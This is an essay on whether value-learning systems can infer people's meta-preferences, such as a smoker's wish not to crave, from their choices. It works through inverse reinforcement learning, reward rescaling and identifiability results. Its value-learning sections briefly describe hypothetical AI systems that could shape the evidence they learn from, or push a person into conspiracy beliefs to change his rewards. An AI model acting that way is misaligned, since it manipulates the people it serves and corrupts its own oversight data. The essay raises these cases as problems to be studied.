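# Can behaviour reveal what people want to want? Identifying meta-preferences in value learning

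## What a meta-preference is and what it would take to identify one

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. The usual example is a smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes she did not want it. Wanting the cigarette is an ordinary preference, and wishing not to want it is a meta-preference, which many philosophers and economists call a second-order preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) also mentions a malevolent person who would prefer not to prefer evil actions, and an idler who would prefer not to prefer shunning work.

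Meta-preferences matter in practice for value learning, the attempt to build AI systems that infer what people value, usually from their choices. A system that observes the smoker will see her buy cigarettes. Whether it could learn from her purchases that she wishes she did not want cigarettes, and how strongly, depends on what that wish consists of and on what we assume about how people choose.

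### Desires about desires

Much of the modern discussion goes back to Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person". Lecture notes from Pomona College set out his definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is whichever first-order desire actually moves her to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. Frankfurt then picks out a narrower class, second-order volitions, in which a person wants a certain desire to be her will. The case that separates the two is a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel their craving, so as to understand them, but has no wish to take the drug. He wants the desire and does not want it to win. The smoker is in nearly the opposite position: she has the desire, it does win, and she would rather it didn't. (She might put up with a faint craving for life if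 it stopped moving her hand towards the packet.)

Frankfurt also describes three addicts. The unwilling addict wants not to want the drug, the wanton addict has never considered whether he wants to want it, and the willing addict is delighted with his condition. Frankfurt used them in an argument about free will, but they pose a problem for anyone who hopes to learn people's wants from their behaviour, since all three take the drug. The difference between the wanton and the other two matters to Frankfurt because he held that having second-order volitions is what makes a creature a person.

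Richard Jeffrey put the idea into the language of decision theory in "Preferences among Preferences" (1974). In Jeffrey's theory the things a person ranks are propositions, roughly sets of ways the world might be. As he argues in *Frameworks for preference* (1974), the person is part of that world, so her own acts are among the things she ranks. Her own preferences can then go on the list too, because "I prefer smoking to abstaining" is a proposition like any other. Write S for smoking, A for abstaining and X ≻ Y for "she prefers X to Y". The smoker's condition is

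S ≻ A
(A ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ A)

and the two lines do not contradict each other, because they rank different pairs of things. Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey’s Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, describes the result as a logic of successive orders, built on a connective that joins two sentences into a new one, so nothing in the grammar stops at the second order. Some philosophers doubt that the notation captures the unwilling addict. On assumptions they find plausible, a minimally rational agent must prefer the first-order preferences she already has, and the second line is then closed to her. That is a smaller worry for value learning than for the theory of rationality, since smokers are under no obligation to be minimally rational.

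The strength of a meta-preference matters as well as its existence. The post *Stanovich on CEV* quotes an example from the psychologist Keith Stanovich's book *Rationality and the Reflective Mind*, in which John, a smoker, would "prefer to prefer not to smoke". John can compare that preference with his liking for cigarettes. If it matters more to him, he has a reason to see his doctor and stay out of smoky bars. But he may sincerely wish he didn't want to smoke and still want to smoke more than he wishes that. Someone who knew only that John has the wish could not tell which preference is stronger.

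### Three readings of "she wants to quit"

In *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, a short talk about AI that would learn people's preferences and respect their meta-preferences, Charlie Steiner describes three things we might mean by saying that a smoker wants to quit. She would take a pill that stopped her smoking if somebody offered it; she has certain emotions and ways of talking that go with wanting to quit; or, if she helped train a superhuman AI, she would try to change its code so that it did not count smoking as one of her real preferences. Steiner does not choose among them. He says that preferences are patterns people use to predict and talk about one another, not something "written in Fortran on the inside of our skulls", and that these behaviours share a pattern but not an essence.

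That may well be right about the word, but it makes meta-preferences harder to measure, because each reading calls for its own evidence. Taking the pill is a choice that changes the chooser, and records of cigarette purchases don't include it. Somebody has to offer the smoker the pill or find a real-life stand-in, such as a clinic. For the emotions and the talk, a researcher has to listen to her and decide how far to believe her. A commenter on *Stanovich on CEV* asks how to tell an actual second-order preference from a mere belief that it is good to think smoking is bad, and nobody in the thread really answers. Hardly any smoker has had the chance to rewrite an AI, so evidence for that reading would have to come from hypothetical questions or from systems built to accept such edits.

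An ordinary person can also have a meta-preference on one reading and lack it on another. A man can talk about quitting for twenty years and still turn down the pill. A woman can take it to protect her lungs and save money without objecting to the craving itself, which she would keep if cigarettes were free and harmless. Someone who enjoys smoking too much to take the pill may still not want a powerful machine to treat cigarettes as one of her deepest values and supply them accordingly.

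Ji's (2024) economics paper, *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, addresses part of this by separating two terms. Ji uses "second-order preference" for behaviour, so that to prefer a preference is to prefer to behave as if one held it, and "second-order desire" for the state of mind. A killer may prefer preferring not to kill, and refrain, while still wishing that the urge would leave him. Similarly, the smoker could get everything she prefers in Ji's sense by forcing herself to abstain, and still want the pill. "Meta-preference" is broader than either term and covers preferences about which preferences one has and about which ones one acts on.

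### From choices to wants

Economists use revealed preference to infer what people want from what they choose. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice and dropping mental states from economic theory. In the simplest version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, X is at least as good as Y for a person if she chooses X from some set of options that also contains Y. Her choices must be consistent: if she takes X when Y is available, she should not elsewhere take Y and reject X when both are available. Most economists did not drop mental states, and treat choice as evidence of a psychological preference. Either way, the method reveals preferences only among a person's options. Jeffrey's condition in *Frameworks for preference* is that the prospect a person chooses ought to be among the highest in her ranking of those she takes to be her options. When the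 smoker decides at the till whether to buy a pack, not craving one isn't among her options.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the machine-learning relative of this. Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or act, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts with the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. To do this, it needs a behavioural model, a rule the programmer assumes for how a person's reward function leads to choices. The rule might be that she always takes the option with the highest reward, or that she takes better options more often than worse ones. Whatever the learner infers depends on that rule. If the smoker lights up and the model assumes she maximises reward without error, then smoking must have a higher reward for her than abstaining. If the model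 allows a craving to override what she values, abstaining may have the higher reward even though she lit up.

Reward functions in IRL are usually defined over states of the world and actions, with no place for preferences the person does not have. To include such preferences, let θ be the smoker's preference state, which fixes what she currently wants, with θ = 1 while she craves and θ = 0 when she does not. Let r_θ(x) be the reward she gets from option x in state θ. While craving, she may still give some weight w to r_0(x), the reward x would give her without the craving. She may also value being free of the craving for its own sake, whatever she then does. Let m be this standing value. Both terms are counterfactual reward components, since they concern a preference state she is not in. Because w multiplies a reward she is not receiving, doubling that reward and halving w changes none of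 the choices the model predicts. The standing value m can go undetected for a simpler reason, which the example of the two learners below shows.

### Identified, partially identified, and merely unknown

A quantity is identified if only one value of it is consistent with the model and unlimited data of a given kind. It is partially identified if such data leave a restricted set of values. Suppose the smoker buys a pack whenever the price is $12 or less and never when it is higher, and suppose she buys exactly when a pack is worth at least its price to her. Then a pack is worth $12 to her, and that number is identified. Now let its worth have two parts, the pleasure of smoking (p) and relief from craving (q), neither of them negative:

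p + q = 12
(p, q) = (2, 10) and (p, q) = (10, 2) both fit every purchase

Pleasure is only partially identified, and p could lie anywhere between 0 and 12. Observing more purchases would not narrow this range, because every purchase depends on p and q only through their sum. More purchases would help if the learner were uncertain about the sum. For example, a learner that had seen her buy at $9 and at $11 and refuse at $14 could infer only that a pack is worth at least $11 and less than $14 to her, and further visits to the shop would close that gap. Evidence of another kind might help identify p, such as what she would pay in a week when the craving had lifted, if she ever has such weeks.

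Economists can tolerate much of this ambiguity. When a utility function records only the order of someone's preferences, any other function that keeps the same order works equally well, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, so the numbers themselves mean little. This is harmless as long as people use the numbers only to predict the kind of choice they were derived from. It becomes a problem when someone uses them to make a new kind of decision on the person's behalf, as an AI assistant is meant to do.

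Two learners each have a complete record of the smoker's choices for a year. Both assign a reward of 3 to a day on which she craves and smokes, 0 to a day on which she craves and abstains, and 0 to whatever she does on a day without the craving. They differ only in m, the value she places on being free of the craving, which one learner puts at 0 and the other at 5 a day. If one cigarette more or less does not end the craving, m adds nothing to either of her daily options, and both learners correctly predict that she will smoke on all 365 days. But they disagree about what an assistant should do if it can book a treatment that permanently removes the craving. With m = 0, the treatment lowers her daily reward from 3 to 0, so the assistant should reorder her cigarettes, whereas with m = 5 it raises her daily reward from 3 to 5, so the assistant should book the treatment. Another year of the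 same data would not reduce this disagreement.

### Armstrong's proposal

In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Stuart Armstrong suggests making the learner model meta-preferences explicitly instead of waiting for them to emerge from choices. He criticises cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which models the human as knowing the true reward function and wanting to maximise it. He argues that people are not like that, and that their departures from the model do not look like "true preferences + noise". People procrastinate and have prejudices they would rather not have. Addicts may want to remain addicts, but if they had never started, they would have wanted never to start. Because the assumption about the human is false, what the AI infers depends on which model of human rationality it uses, and Armstrong can find nothing in the design that would favour, for example, stated preferences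 over revealed ones.

Armstrong's rough model starts with revealed preferences and adds a bias term. Part of the bias comes from unendorsed factors, which are influences on a decision that the person does not want, such as prejudice or worry. The smoker's craving would presumably qualify. The rest comes from decision desiderata, which are properties the person wants her decisions to have but which they lack, such as consistency over time. Armstrong grants that the line between the two is blurry. Something counts as a bias only if the person herself, at some level, endorses treating it as one, so an AI built this way may not decide for itself that smoking is a mistake.

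The phrase "at some level" is needed because meta-preferences can go wrong too. Most people would endorse the principle that options they don't choose should make no difference to their decision. The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser gave a comic example of violating it: after ordering apple pie over blueberry, he heard that there was also cherry and switched to blueberry. But a guest who takes the second-largest piece of cake so as not to seem greedy violates the same principle, and would stand by the choice if asked. Here a meta-meta-preference favours the guest's choice over the principle. Armstrong allows only one level above meta-meta-preferences.

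Armstrong also assumes, for simplicity, that higher-order preferences take precedence over all lower ones. Nobody then needs to measure w or m for the smoker, because any meta-preference against the craving, however faint, wins unless a still higher preference overrules it. But this gives the wrong answer for John, the smoker who sincerely wishes not to want cigarettes but whose desire for them is stronger. Stanovich objects in general to privileging the top of the hierarchy. He prefers Otto Neurath's picture of sailors repairing a boat at sea, who must stand on some planks while they replace others and may find that the one they chose to stand on is rotten. Armstrong is aware of the difficulty. He says that a desire to procrastinate less is good, but not if it means losing too much imagination, and that it is not clear to him how to weigh such things.

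Armstrong assumes that people know their own meta-preferences imperfectly and reveal some of them in what they do, and especially in what they say. To keep the AI from shaping this evidence, he suggests that it use data it cannot influence, perhaps the person's behaviour over the previous year. He then considers adding the meta-preferences the person would have endorsed during that year if asked, but the AI could again influence the evidence by choosing the questions.

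## Why rescaling a counterfactual reward leaves behaviour unchanged

Armstrong's learner lets the higher-order preference win. A learner that does not do this needs values for the weight w and the standing value m. Both are hard to find when people are inconsistent and evidence is limited. But much of the difficulty would remain even if the smoker were perfectly consistent and the learner knew her exact decision rule and had an endless record of her choices.

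### Terms that drop out of a choice

Suppose a person values taking option x at

V(x) = U(x) + h

where U(x) varies from option to option and h is the same whichever she takes. She prefers x to y when U(x) + h is greater than U(y) + h, which happens exactly when U(x) is greater than U(y). We could double h, set it to zero or reverse its sign, and she would go on choosing as before.

Adding the same amount h to the value U(x) of every option leaves a person's choice probabilities unchanged, even if she sometimes makes mistakes. A common behavioural model in IRL makes the chance of choosing x proportional to e^(βV(x)), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Since e^(β(U(x) + h)) equals e^(βU(x)) times e^(βh), adding h multiplies every option's proportion by the same factor, which cancels when we turn the proportions into probabilities.

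Many counterfactual rewards behave like h. A man may wish very much that he loved opera. If nothing he does this evening will make him love it, the wish is equally strong whether he goes to the cinema or stays at home, so nobody could tell from his choice whether he has the wish.

*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) gives this a general form, for utilities that score a decision by what would have happened under the alternatives as well as by what did happen. One of its examples, put in medical terms, is a doctor who scores a point if the patient would survive on the old drug and another if the patient would survive on the new one, whichever she prescribes. She is therefore always indifferent between prescribing the two drugs. She would still rather treat people who would all survive on the new drug than people who would die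 on either, so her scoring affects only choices between populations.

Koch and colleagues also show how much of a utility function we could recover from choices within one population. Suppose we know the doctor's beliefs about her patients and her ranking of every possible treatment policy, including policies nobody could follow because they depend on how each patient would have fared on the other drug. By a theorem they take from David Kreps's textbook on choice, we could still recover her utility only up to a common positive multiple and an added term. That term can depend in any way on the patient's characteristics and on how the patient would fare on each drug, but not on what she prescribes.

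Counterfactual terms that depend on the choice can change behaviour, and regret is the obvious example. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with every probability divided by four, so nobody who maximises the expected utility of money would make both choices. Koch and colleagues show that a utility function can reproduce both if it includes pleasure at escaping a worse result and strong enough regret at missing a better one. The regret does not cancel because it depends on which gamble the person took.

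The smoker could have a term like that too. Write R₁(x) for the reward of x while she craves and R₀(x) for its reward when she is free of the craving. At the till she might choose by R₁(x) + w·R₀(x), which gives her craving-free reward a weight of w. Suppose smoking has reward 1 and abstaining 0 while she craves, and the reverse when she is free. Smoking then scores 1 and abstaining scores w, so she smokes if w is below 1. Here w does affect her daily behaviour, but an observer sees only the net pull towards the cigarette, 1 − w. A craving of strength 1 with w = 0.4 looks the same as a craving of strength 0.6 with w = 0, just as the price she would pay for a pack did not separate the pleasure of smoking from the relief from craving. To avoid this complication, w will apply from here on only to what happens to her in the other state.

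### A chooser who looks across states

Let θ be the state the chooser is in and θ′ some other state. She values an outcome x that she gets in her present state at R_θ(x). An outcome x that she would get in the other state she values at

w·R_θ′(x) + m

If w = 1 and m = 0, she treats the rewards of the other state as if they were her present ones. If w = 0, she does not care whether the preferences she would have there are satisfied, though she may still like or dislike the idea of having them. A negative w is also possible, since someone who dreads becoming cruel may hope that her cruel self would be thwarted.

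Consider a person who never makes a choice that changes her state. Each time, she compares R_θ(x) with R_θ(y), and neither w nor m comes into it, so any values of the two fit everything she does. This holds even if her state changes by itself overnight. Tomorrow's value is then the same whatever she does today, and it drops out like h. (If she orders tomorrow's dinner today, for a self with different tastes, her order shows whether w is positive. It shows nothing about the size of w, provided she makes no mistakes, and nothing at all about m.)

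Now let some of her choices change her state. She compares R_θ(x), what she can have as she is, with w·R_θ′(x′) + m, what she would have after the change. Both w and m now matter to what she does. But take any positive number c, multiply every reward in the other state by it, and divide w by it:

(w/c)·(c·R_θ′(x′)) + m = w·R_θ′(x′) + m

Her choices between states stay the same. So do her choices once she is in θ′, because multiplying all her rewards there by the same positive number doesn't change their order. An observer who watches her before and after the change, for however long, therefore cannot tell whether she gives full weight to modest rewards or half weight to rewards twice as large.

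The zero point of the other state's reward is just as arbitrary. Adding k to every reward in θ′ and subtracting w·k from m leaves the total unchanged. The value of m, the number that looks most like a pure meta-preference, therefore depends on where we put zero. For the smoker, the zero chosen for a free day determines how much of the wish to be rid of the craving counts as valuing freedom for its own sake, and how much counts as looking forward to the rewards of a free day.

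### The smoker and the pill

In the smoker example above, a cigarette is worth 1 and abstaining is worth 0 on days when she has a craving, and these values are reversed on days when she doesn't. For simplicity, she smokes at most one cigarette a day. If she has no way to end the craving, she smokes on craving days and abstains on the others, and every pair of values for w and m predicts this behaviour.

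Then a clinic offers a pill that lifts the craving for a day. If she takes it she will not smoke, and from where she now stands the day is worth w·1 + m. Without the pill the day is worth 1. If all we see is that she accepts the pill when it is free, we learn that w + m is at least 1. A price tells us more. Suppose she will pay up to 0.5 for it, with half the worth of a cigarette to a craving smoker as the unit of payment. Then

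w + m − 0.5 = 1, so w + m = 1.5

Both (w = 1, m = 0.5) and (w = 0.5, m = 1) satisfy this. So do (w = 0, m = 1.5), which describes a woman who cares very much about being free but not about the satisfactions of a free day, and (w = 1.5, m = 0), which describes a woman who cares only about those satisfactions.

We can separate these by varying what happens to her in the free state. Suppose she is an actress who has to smoke on stage that evening. If she takes the pill, she will smoke without wanting to, and the day is worth w·0 + m. If she doesn't, she smokes as usual and the day is worth 1. Her top price for the pill is now m − 1. The woman with w = 1 and m = 0.5 will take it only if someone pays her 0.5, while the woman with w = 0.5 and m = 1 is indifferent to taking it free. The top price on an ordinary day minus the top price on a theatre day equals w.

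At least, it is w if R₀ runs from 0 to 1. The table gives five accounts of the smoker and what each predicts.

| R₀ of a cigarette | R₀ of none | w | m | Top price, ordinary day | Top price, theatre day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The theatre day distinguishes the top row from the other four, but no further offer of this kind could distinguish those four from one another. Yet she gives her free self's rewards their full weight in one of them and a quarter of it in another, and in one of the four m is 1.5, as large as the whole value of the day.

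Fixing the range of R₀ at 0 to 1 does no harm when predicting what she will pay for the pill, but it assumes that the difference in reward between smoking and not smoking is as large on a free day as on a craving day. Nobody has checked this assumption, and it does not look very likely, since few non-smokers take much satisfaction in each cigarette they don't smoke. If R₀ really runs only from 0 to 0.1, the last four rows describe a woman with w = 5, who cares more about the small satisfactions of her free days than she will on those days.

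Rescaling does not change the product of w and a second weight, which we can find if we also watch her choose in the other direction. Suppose that on free days she sometimes faces priced offers that would bring the craving back, and let w′ be the weight she then gives to the rewards of a craving day. Doubling R₀ halves w but doubles w′, because on free days she weighs everything else against R₀. If we find weights of 0.5 and 0.4 on one scale, we might find 0.25 and 0.8 on another, and the product is 0.2 on both. If she counted the rewards of the two states equally on both kinds of day, both weights would be 1 and so would their product. A product of 0.2 therefore means that she does not do this on any scale, though we cannot tell on which kind of day the bias lies.

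### Borrowing a unit

Her mistakes might provide a common unit for the two rewards. Suppose she smokes on 88% of her craving days and abstains on 73% of her free ones. Under the exponential rule above, the log odds of choosing the better option equal β times the difference in reward between the two options. The log odds are about 2 when she craves and 1 when she is free. If β is the same in both states, the difference in reward between smoking and abstaining is twice as large when she craves, so R₀ runs from 0 to 0.5 on the scale where R₁ runs from 0 to 1. With a price of 0 on theatre days, w is 1.

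But each percentage fixes only the product of β and a difference in reward. If the craving makes her more single-minded, so that β is twice as high on craving days, the same percentages imply that the two differences are equal and w is 0.5. Equal noise across states is an assumption about the person, and a doubtful one for cravings, since a craving might make her choices steadier by narrowing her attention or more erratic by upsetting her. Noisy choices are more promising as evidence about rewards within one state.

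Measuring the rewards in money raises the same problem. She might pay up to $2 for a cigarette while craving and $1 on a free day to avoid smoking one. The difference in reward between smoking and not smoking is twice as large on the craving day only if a dollar matters equally to her in both states. It may not, since people often spend money during a craving that they later want back.

Prices are still useful. In *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, Strack and Taubinsky (2026) study people who choose in advance and may later revise their choice. They find that revisions alone support fewer conclusions about time inconsistency than economists may have thought, but that inconsistency can be identified when one can put a price on the alternatives. Similarly, the price of the pill turned w + m ≥ 1 into an equation. The equation is in units of what a cigarette is worth to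 her while she craves, and it leaves open what a free day is worth to her while she is living through it.

### Hayashi's layers of selves

Apart from the theorem that Koch and colleagues take from Kreps, all the steps up to this point are elementary algebra, and anyone can check them with a pencil. A published theorem in economics covers much the same ground without assuming the straight-line form w·R + m. Hayashi (2024), in *Meta-preference, endogenous preference formation and dynamic choice*, begins with someone who says that she wants to acquire a taste for complex music. If she doesn't like such music now, the concerts she will attend once she has the taste look like a waste of evenings. If she does like it already, she has no taste to acquire. So why would she pay for lessons? (The University of Glasgow's staff page, *Professor Takashi Hayashi*, lists the paper in the *Journal of Economic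 Theory* for 2026.)

Hayashi's answer is that her present self judges that life with the taste will be happier, and cares about the happiness of the self who will live it. To make this precise he defines preferences backwards from a last period, T. In that period there is nothing left to rank except what to consume. In each earlier period t the person ranks life courses, and a life course is a triple

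z_t = (c_t, z_{t+1}, θ_{t+1})

where c_t is what she consumes now, z_{t+1} is the life course that starts next period and θ_{t+1} is the preference she hands on to her next self. Her present preference, θ_t, is a ranking of such triples, and in ranking them she ranks preferences too. Each θ_t is therefore a meta-preference, except in the last period.

Hayashi imposes two axioms. Current Consumption Separability requires that what the agent consumes today not affect how she ranks pairs, each consisting of a future life and a future preference. This sets aside the usual economic account of acquired tastes, in which consuming something now directly raises the value of consuming it later. In Hayashi's model, listening today can still help her acquire the taste, but only by changing what is feasible for her, as practice does. Dynamic Consistency requires that, once she has settled which preference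 her next self will have, she rank that self's possible lives as that self would.

Hayashi proves that preferences built up in this way satisfy the axioms if and only if utility functions U represent them and fit together as

U_θt(z_t) = W_θt( c_t, φ( U_θt+1(z_{t+1}) ) )

The function φ rescales the next self's utility for her own life, and W combines the result with present consumption. Both functions are increasing in the next self's utility, and φ can differ for every pair of present and next preferences. Our w·R + m is the special case in which φ is a straight line with slope w and intercept m, and the next period is the last. Dynamic Consistency also requires the slope to be positive, so his model cannot represent a person who hopes her cruel self would be thwarted.

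Hayashi's uniqueness result allows far more freedom than the constants c and k did. We can replace each self's utility function with any increasing transformation of it (a logarithm, say, where the utilities are positive), and the ranking of life courses stays the same as long as we adjust W and φ to undo the change. Hayashi notes that an outside observer cannot distinguish the scale of the later self's utility from the present self's rescaling of it, since both are subjective parts of the same meta-preference. He compares the present self to a parent who invests in a child's personality. A mother would pay the same fees for years of piano lessons whether she expected her daughter to get moderate pleasure from playing and cared about that pleasure a great deal, or expected enormous pleasure and cared about it less.

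An observer can make φ as large as he likes by shrinking the utility it applies to, and the predicted choices stay the same. A person's choices therefore can't establish that her present and next preferences are more "familiar" with each other, which is how Hayashi interprets a larger φ.

Hayashi sets φ(U) = U in his applications, for simplicity. One application concerns a person who can invest in becoming more patient, and another a person who can invest in a taste, with a discount factor β on the future (unrelated to noise). The taste model can then be used to measure what she would give up to acquire the taste. Suppose there are only two periods, the later one consists of a single concert that is worth nothing to her without the taste, and β = 0.9. If she will give up present consumption worth 90 to get the taste, the concert must be worth 100 to her later self. With φ(U) = U/2, it must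 be worth 200. Setting φ(U) = U is a reasonable simplification for the economics, but it assumes how much the present self counts the later one.

*A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, by Douglas Bernheim and colleagues, builds in a weight similar to w from the start. People in the model adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences, and a trait called mindset flexibility sets the relative weights a person puts on her current and anticipated worldviews. To say that she gives her anticipated worldview a third of the weight, we need both worldviews' judgements on one scale. Unless something outside her choices fixes that scale, we can again change it and adjust the weight to match without changing the choices the model predicts.

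Bernheim and colleagues have also described what Ji calls the non-comparability problem. When a person chooses a menu, the set of options she will face later, her choices do not uniquely reveal the feelings she has while choosing it. Policies based only on observed choices may therefore leave her worse off. The lemma about h explains part of this. By the time she chooses from the menu, she has already had those feelings, so they are the same whichever option she picks.

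Some axioms do yield a unique representation. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices* (Ji, 2026) gives such axioms, within expected-utility theory, for an evaluator who judges other people's choices both by their outcome and by what they reveal about the chooser's preferences, like a wife who wants her husband to want to do the dishes. This does not conflict with Hayashi's result, because Hayashi's music lover instead ranks lives that she would live with different preferences. Expected-utility theory also uses choices among gambles, which show how large one difference in value is compared with another. For the smoker, these choices would rule out logarithms and other curved transformations of R₁. They would not show how R₀ compares with R₁, because her choices among gambles over free days while she craves again reveal only w·R₀ + m.

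### Probability and utility

Decision theorists met a similar entanglement long ago, in trying to infer what people believe from how they bet. Suppose a woman is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1,000 if her house floods this year and one that pays $1,000 if it does not. Perhaps she thinks a flood as likely as not and values the money equally either way. Or perhaps she puts the chance of a flood at a quarter and would find the money three times as useful with water in the kitchen. Her value for a ticket x is

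P(flood)·u(x, flood) + P(dry)·u(x, dry)

and her bets depend on the products only. This is state-dependent utility: how much a thing is worth to her depends on which state of the world comes about. Koch and colleagues trace the problem to work by Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, to Rubin, and to an exchange of letters between Robert Aumann and Leonard Savage. Their own version is general. Replace the probabilities P by others, Q, that rule out nothing P allows, multiply each utility by P/Q, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

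For the smoker, w corresponds to the probability and R₀ to the utility in a state. The counterpart to m is how bad the flood itself would be, apart from any ticket. This adds the same amount to the value of both tickets, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. A woman who would be ruined by a flood and one who has been hoping for an excuse to move could therefore place identical bets.

The parallel is imperfect, and the differences make the smoker's case harder. Probabilities must add up to 1, while nothing restricts w. We can also learn about probabilities from evidence other than bets. If the woman is well informed, the probability she gives to a flood should be close to the figure in the flood records, and from that we can work out what the money is worth to her in each case. There are no records of how much a free day is worth to the person having it, unless we count what that person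 says about it.

Koch and colleagues propose to solve their own problem by asking the decision-maker to compare across populations as well as within one. A government that can afford a programme in only one of two cities has to make such a comparison. If a person ranks every combination of policy and population, and the ranking meets the standard axioms of expected utility, her utility function is unique up to a positive multiple and a constant. The pill does part of this for the smoker, since it makes her choose between states. Enough such offers would fix how much she values, while craving, every outcome in either state, on a single scale. For the free state, however, they fix only the sum w·R₀(x) + m. To divide that sum into a weight, a reward and a standing value, we would have to know how large the rewards of the free state are when she is in it, and we cannot learn that from her ranking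 while craving.

Some economists would reply that the division is then meaningless, because two accounts of a person that predict the same choices in all circumstances are the same account in different notation. This reply is correct if utility is only a summary of choices. It is harder to accept for someone who thinks that how good a day free of craving feels is a fact about the smoker. It also doesn't help anyone who wants to use R₀ separately, for instance to decide how much the free self's interests should count against the craving self's.

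### What value learning has made of the point

The value-learning literature seems to have no standard statement of the rescaling result for counterfactual rewards, though several papers come close. The nearest familiar idea is reward ambiguity in IRL. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) repeat Amin and Singh's distinction between representational and experimental unidentifiability. Representational unidentifiability means that adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change which behaviour is optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann call this unproblematic because it preserves the order of preferences.

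Doubling both R₁ and everything the smoker attributes to the free state changes nothing of substance, just as converting every price in a shop into another currency doesn't change what the goods are worth. Doubling R₀ and halving w also keeps her current preferences in the same order, so her behaviour does not change. But R₀ has doubled relative to R₁, so a system that added the two together, or compared how well she does in each state, could reach a different decision about the pill.

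The lemma also helps explain why Armstrong, in *Learning (meta-)preferences*, could not see how to weight preferences against meta-preferences. No record of ordinary behaviour would give him the weights, because the meta-preference in such behaviour is often a term that all the options share.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, have the most explicit model of preference states in this literature. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the AI system's actions can move the person from one state to another. In one example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories, which has a reward of −100 in his natural state and 100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. They acknowledge in a footnote that the conflict between the two Bobs depends on the numbers they chose. Dividing all of conspiracist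 Bob's rewards by 100 would not remove the conflict, because he would still want as many conspiracy theories as he could get, and it would not change Bob's choices in either state. But a system that added up Bob's rewards over time, using the reward function he had at each moment, would need many more days of him as a conspiracy theorist to make up for the initial −100.

Carroll and colleagues assume that the system already knows the reward functions, including their scales. They grant that in practice it would have to learn them, but argue that the assumption strengthens their conclusion, since choosing what to optimise is hard even with full knowledge. That is fair for their argument, but a learner would face a further difficulty, because it could not tell from Bob's choices in each state whether the 100 should be a 1.

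They also say that their framework cannot express meta-preferences explicitly. Bob's dislike of being turned into a conspiracy theorist appears only as a low reward for what the system does to him. They suggest that stating it directly would require a reward function that evaluates changes from one reward function to another. In the smoker's case, such a function could include m. A learner could then look for evidence of m, starting with offers like the pill, but it would have to decide where zero lies on a day without craving before it could report a number for m.

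## What varied environments and noisy choices can settle

Before a learner can look for m or w, it helps to know how much of an ordinary reward function a person's choices reveal. IRL researchers have worked this out in detail for someone who has one reward function throughout. In their standard setting, a Markov decision process, she takes an act a in state s, moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a, and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). She multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step she has to wait for it, and tries to maximise the total. The observer knows γ and the transition probabilities, and watches long enough to learn exactly how often she takes each act in each state.

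### Changes that leave behaviour alone

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Potential shaping is less obvious. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described it in 1999. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state and let

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The person receives a bonus on arriving in a state and loses a larger amount on leaving. The loss comes one step later, so discounting makes the two cancel.

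Suppose a man leaving work can go straight home for a reward of 5, or stop at a café for a reward of 2 and then go home for a reward of 4. With γ = 0.9, the route through the café is worth 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6, so he prefers it by 0.6. Now let Φ be 10 at the café and 0 elsewhere. Arriving at the café brings 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, and leaving it brings 4 − 10 = −6. The route is still worth 11 − 0.9 × 6 = 5.6. Under the original rewards he mildly enjoys both the coffee and the walk home, while under the new ones he loves arriving at the café and hates leaving it, yet he still prefers this route by 0.6.

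Redistribution over successor states changes how an act's reward is spread over its possible results but keeps the average the same. Suppose a woman takes chocolates from a box in which half have nuts and half have cream, and she can't tell them apart. If a chocolate is worth 2 to her on average, she may like both kinds equally, or she may value a nut at 6 and a cream at −2. She will take chocolates just as often in either case.

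### Perfect choosers and noisy ones

The behavioural model determines which of these changes an observer can rule out. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give exact answers for several models in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Their optimal agent always takes a best act and, when several tie, takes each of them some of the time. The observer then learns which acts are best in each state, but not how much better they are. The strength of the man's preference for the café could be 0.6 or 600. The observer cannot detect any of the three changes, or any other change that keeps the same acts best.

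A Boltzmann-rational person follows the exponential rule, with V replaced by Q, the discounted total reward she can expect if she takes an act now and chooses as well as possible afterwards. Skalse and colleagues prove that any change to her rewards alters her behaviour unless it consists only of potential shaping and redistribution. Scaling her rewards, for example, changes how often she makes mistakes. If β is 1, a Boltzmann-rational man with a margin of 0.6 in favour of the café stops there on 65% of evenings, or 77% if we double all his rewards.

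That result assumes the observer knows β. If the observer has to infer β too, the scale is again undetermined. Skalse and colleagues warn that other forms of noise may reveal nothing about the size of rewards. They find the same ambiguity in a close relative of the Boltzmann model, in which the person earns a bonus for varied behaviour (entropy regularisation).

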